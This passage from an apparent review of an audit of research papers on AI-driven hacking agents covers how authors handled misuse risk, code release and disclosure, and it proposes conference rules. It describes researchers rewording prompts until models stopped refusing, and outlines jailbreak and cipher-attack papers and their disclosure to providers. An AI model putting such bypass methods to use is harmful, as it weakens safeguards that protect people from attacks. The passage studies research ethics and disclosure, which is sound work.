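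| Effect of better future models | 17% mentioned it, but only 4% as a danger |
| Safety of the experiment itself | 91% described at least one precaution, such as an isolated test network |
| Review by an ethics board | Nine papers might have needed one but reported none |
| New software flaws | One paper found a new flaw, and reported it to the vendor |
| Bypassed model safeguards | 17% bypassed them, and none reported telling the provider |
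| Release | 39% released code, 11% printed attack prompts without the full code, 7% restricted access for security reasons, and 43% did not mention availability |
| Advice for defenders | 7% gave advice specific to AI attackers, and 24% gave general advice |

Happe coded every paper and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. This is a reasonable check, although they don't report how often the coders disagreed. Five of the papers are their own, including one that bypassed a model's safeguards without reporting it.

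Their main finding is that 31 papers (57%) recognised the risk of misuse, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete measure against it. They counted three kinds of measure: reporting a flaw or bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Authors took much more care to contain the agent during testing than to prevent other people from using it afterwards.

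The size of the gap depends on what counts as a countermeasure. If general advice such as "keep your software updated" counts, the share of papers with a countermeasure rises to 33%. Keeping code private doesn't count unless the team gave security as the reason. Happe and Cito also tried a very generous assumption, that every team that didn't mention its code had withheld it as a precaution. Even then, 38 papers had some countermeasure, while 52 showed some awareness of danger.

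Papers that released code or prompts acknowledged the risk of misuse more often than papers that did not (70% compared with 44%). With only 27 papers in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the hope that requiring authors to write about misuse will make them more reluctant to release code or prompts.

### Whether jailbreak papers are similar

In the papers that Happe and Cito studied, bypassing a model's refusal was usually a minor step. The researchers wanted an agent that could break into a test network, and when the model refused, they reworded the request until it stopped refusing. Many probably didn't think of this as a discovery. Jailbreak researchers have more reason to report a bypass because it is their main finding, and Zou, Chao and Schwarz all say that they or their colleagues told the companies. The figure of zero is also uncertain because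 it comes from only nine papers. If those nine were a random sample of such work, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 30%.

Jailbreak researchers could handle release better or worse than other researchers. They study misuse, so they are unlikely to overlook it. Yet *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found that code repositories rarely included ethical considerations, which suggests that what authors write about ethics in a paper is often missing from the repository.

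*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January. The disclosure process was still under way when they submitted the paper. The paper also offers a database of prompt templates so that others can reproduce the attack.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) was harder to bring to the companies' attention. Its authors emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May, but received no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers whose addresses they had found on papers, and one agreed to pass on a detailed report. They also filled in OpenAI's form. Their statement says they are "not releasing our findings for now", to give the companies time. But the paper was online by September, so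 they may have written that sentence for the reviewers and never updated it.

Both teams could tick a box marked "responsible disclosure", even though one planned to share its templates during disclosure and the other planned to wait.

### What the rules can enforce

Most of the 54 papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit describes what authors did when less was required. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the risks. They would rather have conferences ask what concrete steps prevent misuse and what harm remains. Those questions are harder to answer with a standard paragraph, and a false claim about whether code is public would be easy to catch.

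The larger difficulty is that ethics review can come too late. USENIX and IEEE S&P let authors post a preprint during review, and NDSS discourages this but doesn't forbid it, so an ethics committee might object to an attack that thousands of people have already downloaded. Rejecting the paper would then punish the authors without withdrawing the attack. Banning preprints would be a poor remedy, since researchers in a fast-moving field would send their work elsewhere.

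Conferences have some influence over what authors do before submission, because many people who post preprints also want a published paper. A submission form could ask when the authors told each affected developer and when they first made the attack public anywhere, including on social media. The conference could then reject a paper if its authors went public first without a good reason, such as the attack already circulating. Authors who knew this rule would have to think about disclosure before posting, when it can still make a difference. The form would need to go to someone other than the reviewers, since a link to a preprint reveals who wrote it.

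A rule like this wouldn't affect hobbyists, criminals or anyone else who isn't trying to publish at a conference. It also wouldn't help a researcher whose report goes unanswered, unless the conference accepted a documented attempt to report.
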